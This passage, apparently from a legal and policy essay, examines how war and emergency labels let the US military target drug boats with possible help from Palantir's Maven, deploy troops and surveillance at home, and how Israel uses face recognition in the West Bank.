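Southern Command, which runs the operation, has Palantir's Maven system, which can identify objects in hundreds of kilometres of imagery and offer the operator a choice of weapons. A former adviser to the command said Maven once helped find a drug boat that officers then boarded. But the command refuses to say whether Maven has helped choose boats to destroy, according to theiceman's *Why won’t the Pentagon say if it’s using AI*. A source told the same newsletter that Special Operations Command, whose commander ordered the second strike on 2 September, did not use Maven. General Francis Donovan, who leads Southern Command, told senators in March 2026 that "there were only humans involved" in one recent decision, although data had helped them.

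Bloomberg Law's *Southern Command Seeks to Boost Use of Palantir’s Maven System* (2026) reported that the command wanted another $3 million for Maven. The request shows that the command values the system, but it doesn't show that the command has used Maven to kill anyone. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in early 2025 the operation's name, "Southern Spear," referred to a project in which uncrewed vessels watched for smugglers.

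With or without AI, the war label allows a kind of target list that police could not use. The military's orders reportedly require "reasonable certainty" that the adult men aboard are members or affiliates of a listed group, but not that anyone knows who they are. Representative Sara Jacobs said officials told her that an affiliate could be up to three hops away from a member, which means a contact of a contact of a contact. If everyone has 40 contacts and none of them overlap, three hops from one member reach:

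40 + 40² + 40³ = 65,640 people

The true number would be smaller because real contacts overlap a good deal, but software that maps phone records could still produce a very long list from one name. Officials classed only one of the 11 people on the first boat as a member. Under policing rules, a link like that might justify following a boat but could never justify sinking it.

### Who can check it

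The Justice Department's opinion effectively binds the military's own lawyers. Congress could overrule the president, but attempts to stop the attacks failed in both houses in 2025. The Pentagon's inspector general is examining whether Southern Command followed the official targeting process, according to Military Times' *Pentagon watchdog evaluating US military's strikes on alleged drug boats* (2026). The evaluation could expose sloppy work, but a finding that the command followed the process would not show that the process is lawful.

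Two lawsuits may get further. *Court Hears Arguments on Releasing Memo*, from the Center for Constitutional Rights, describes the suit it and the ACLU brought to make the government publish the memo. In January 2026, relatives of Chad Joseph and Rishi Samaroo sued for damages in Boston. The two men, both Trinidadians, had told their wives they were coming home from Venezuela.

A captured smuggler could have asked a judge to rule directly on whether there was a war. But American forces sent home all three survivors they rescued. Military officials reportedly admitted to members of Congress that they did not have enough evidence to hold or prosecute such people, even though the military had just tried to kill them.

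### Soldiers in American cities

By Just Security's count, Trump sent more than 8,000 National Guard members and Marines to six American cities in 2025 to police protests. He said he was also fighting crime in some of them. He did not claim that the law of armed conflict applied, but he argued in court that protests against immigration raids amounted to a rebellion or made it impossible to enforce federal law.

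The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use federal troops to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The Act does not cover Guard members serving under a state governor. The main exception is the Insurrection Act. It lets the president send troops when a state asks for help against an insurrection, when rebellion or unlawful obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law in the ordinary way, or when violence deprives people of their rights and the state will not protect them. A president last used it in 1992, during riots in Los Angeles.

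Trump relied instead on a narrower law that lets him take control of a state's National Guard if there is a rebellion or he is "unable with the regular forces" to enforce federal law. A federal appeals court held in June 2025 that judges may review such a claim but must defer heavily to the president. In September a trial judge found that troops in Los Angeles had broken the Posse Comitatus Act by setting up roadblocks and controlling crowds, though the appeals court suspended the ruling. In October a judge Trump had appointed found his account of Portland, Oregon, "simply untethered to the facts" and blocked a deployment there.

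On 23 December 2025, in *Trump v. Illinois*, the Supreme Court refused by six votes to three to let the Guard deployment in Chicago go ahead while the case continued. The majority concluded that "regular forces" probably means the professional military, not civilian officers. On that reading, the president can call up the Guard under this clause only where soldiers could legally enforce the law, and he had not identified any law that let them do so in Chicago. A week later, Trump announced that he would withdraw the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland.

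That was an interim ruling on one statute, and it did not affect the Insurrection Act. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed only with the result, warned that it might lead presidents to use regular troops. In January 2026 Trump threatened to invoke the Insurrection Act over protests in Minneapolis. If a president does so, a court may find it hard to overrule him, because the Supreme Court held in 1827, under an earlier militia law, that the president alone decides whether the emergency exists.

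Even under the Insurrection Act, soldiers act only as police. They would still have to follow the Constitution's limits on searches and shootings, so they could not legally use software to pick out members of a protest group and fire at them.

### Lending the military's cameras

Surveillance is easier to bring in than troops. Without an insurrection, federal law lets the military do the following for civilian police:

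- pass on information it has collected in its normal operations
- lend equipment and train officers to use it
- operate some equipment itself, including aircraft for reconnaissance, mainly in cases involving drugs, immigration, customs or terrorism

Soldiers still may not take a direct part in searches, seizures or arrests, but an Air Force crew could film a suspected smuggler's house from above and send the video to the police, who could run their own face recognition on it. The same flight over a march would be harder to justify, unless someone described the march as a terrorism case.

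The 2020 protests offer a precedent. Defense One's *How Trump’s DC takeover could supercharge surveillance* reports that authorities flew an RC-26B, a military reconnaissance plane, and that the FBI sent a Cessna with "dirtboxes", which imitate phone masts to collect data from mobile phones. The Air Force's inspector general later found that the RC-26B crews had not tracked individual protesters. But the Guard had failed to get the defence secretary's approval, partly because officials did not regard the plane as an intelligence aircraft, a label that determined who had to approve its use. The Secret Service also used phone interceptors in 2020 and 2021 in ways that its department's inspector general found unlawful.

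Federal control can also remove local limits. Washington's government ended a face recognition pilot in 2021, after police had used it to identify a protester. Defense One points out that local bans on such technology do not bind the military or police under federal control, and that civilian review boards may have no power even to find out what equipment those forces use.

### Calling domestic groups foreign

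The Army's CONUS Intel programme grew out of presidents' decisions to send troops to several riots in the 1960s. Commanders wanted to know where the next riot would be, which was reasonable, but that does not explain why the Army infiltrated women's groups. After Christopher Pyle, the former intelligence officer, exposed the programme in 1970, the Senate held hearings and the Pentagon banned most collection of this kind.

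In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court voted five to four to dismiss a suit by people the Army had watched. It held that they could not sue just because surveillance made them afraid to speak, and that they had to show a more specific harm. Anyone who suspects that an agency has run a language model over their posts would face the same difficulty.

In the same year, the court ruled that the government needs a warrant to wiretap a domestic group, even for reasons of national security. It expressly left open the rule for foreign powers and their agents. This gives the government a reason to label a domestic group a foreign agent, because the warrant requirement might not apply then.

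Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7) on 25 September 2025, two weeks after a gunman murdered the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Its stated aim is to counter domestic terrorism and organised political violence. Just Security objects that it is broad enough to reach people who merely oppose the administration, because it links such violence to "anti-American", anti-capitalist and anti-Christian views. The memorandum also calls for investigating non-profit groups and their funders under the law on foreign agents.

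A government should investigate people who pay for political murder, whatever their politics. Calling a domestic group terrorist has less legal effect than it seems to, because American law has no list of domestic terrorist organisations that carries penalties like the foreign one. But the administration has also put European antifa groups on the foreign list. An American organisation that has had even slight dealings with one of them may become a subject of foreign intelligence collection. Analysts could search purchased data and intercepted messages for its contacts, and a language model could look for people who share its opinions. If the government uses only the domestic label, it cannot use these foreign intelligence powers and has to rely on ordinary criminal investigation or data it can buy.

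A foreign group can challenge its listing in a federal appeals court in Washington, but the American organisation cannot, because it is not on the list. It may never learn that anyone searched for it. The surveillance court would examine the label mainly if the government asked to wiretap the organisation.

### Occupied territory

During an occupation, which can last decades, the same soldiers may have to both fight and keep order. The Hague Regulations of 1907 require an occupying army to maintain public order. Soldiers should follow policing rules when they deal with ordinary crime and unrest. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 also lets them take necessary measures of "control and security" over civilians, but it gives no guidance on databases of faces.

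Israel has controlled the West Bank since 1967. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that soldiers there used a phone app called Blue Wolf to photograph Palestinians and match them to a database. The app showed the soldier a colour indicating whether to let the person go or detain them. Units competed to take the most photographs, for prizes such as a night off. In 2023 Amnesty International described a second system, Red Wolf, at checkpoints in Hebron. It scans the faces of Palestinians who need to pass, often to reach their own homes, and adds those it does not recognise to its records.

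The army defended its surveillance as routine security work against terrorism. Israel has suffered many attacks from the West Bank, and a soldier at a checkpoint needs some way to find a wanted man. But policing rules normally require the state to suspect a person before it takes their biometric data, and a system that enrols everybody takes it without suspicion. Inside Israel, the government's own privacy regulator opposed a plan for police to use face recognition in public places. Palestinians in Hebron live under military orders, while Israeli settlers in the same streets live under Israeli civil law.

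An occupying army may thus collect far more information than a police force normally could, but when there is no fighting it may not kill people merely for belonging to a category. Palestinians can petition Israel's Supreme Court against the military, an option the crews of the drug boats did not have. The court has sometimes ruled against the army, as in 2004, when it ordered changes to the route of the West Bank barrier. But it usually accepts commanders' judgements about security, and a petitioner would need to know how a secret system had classified him.
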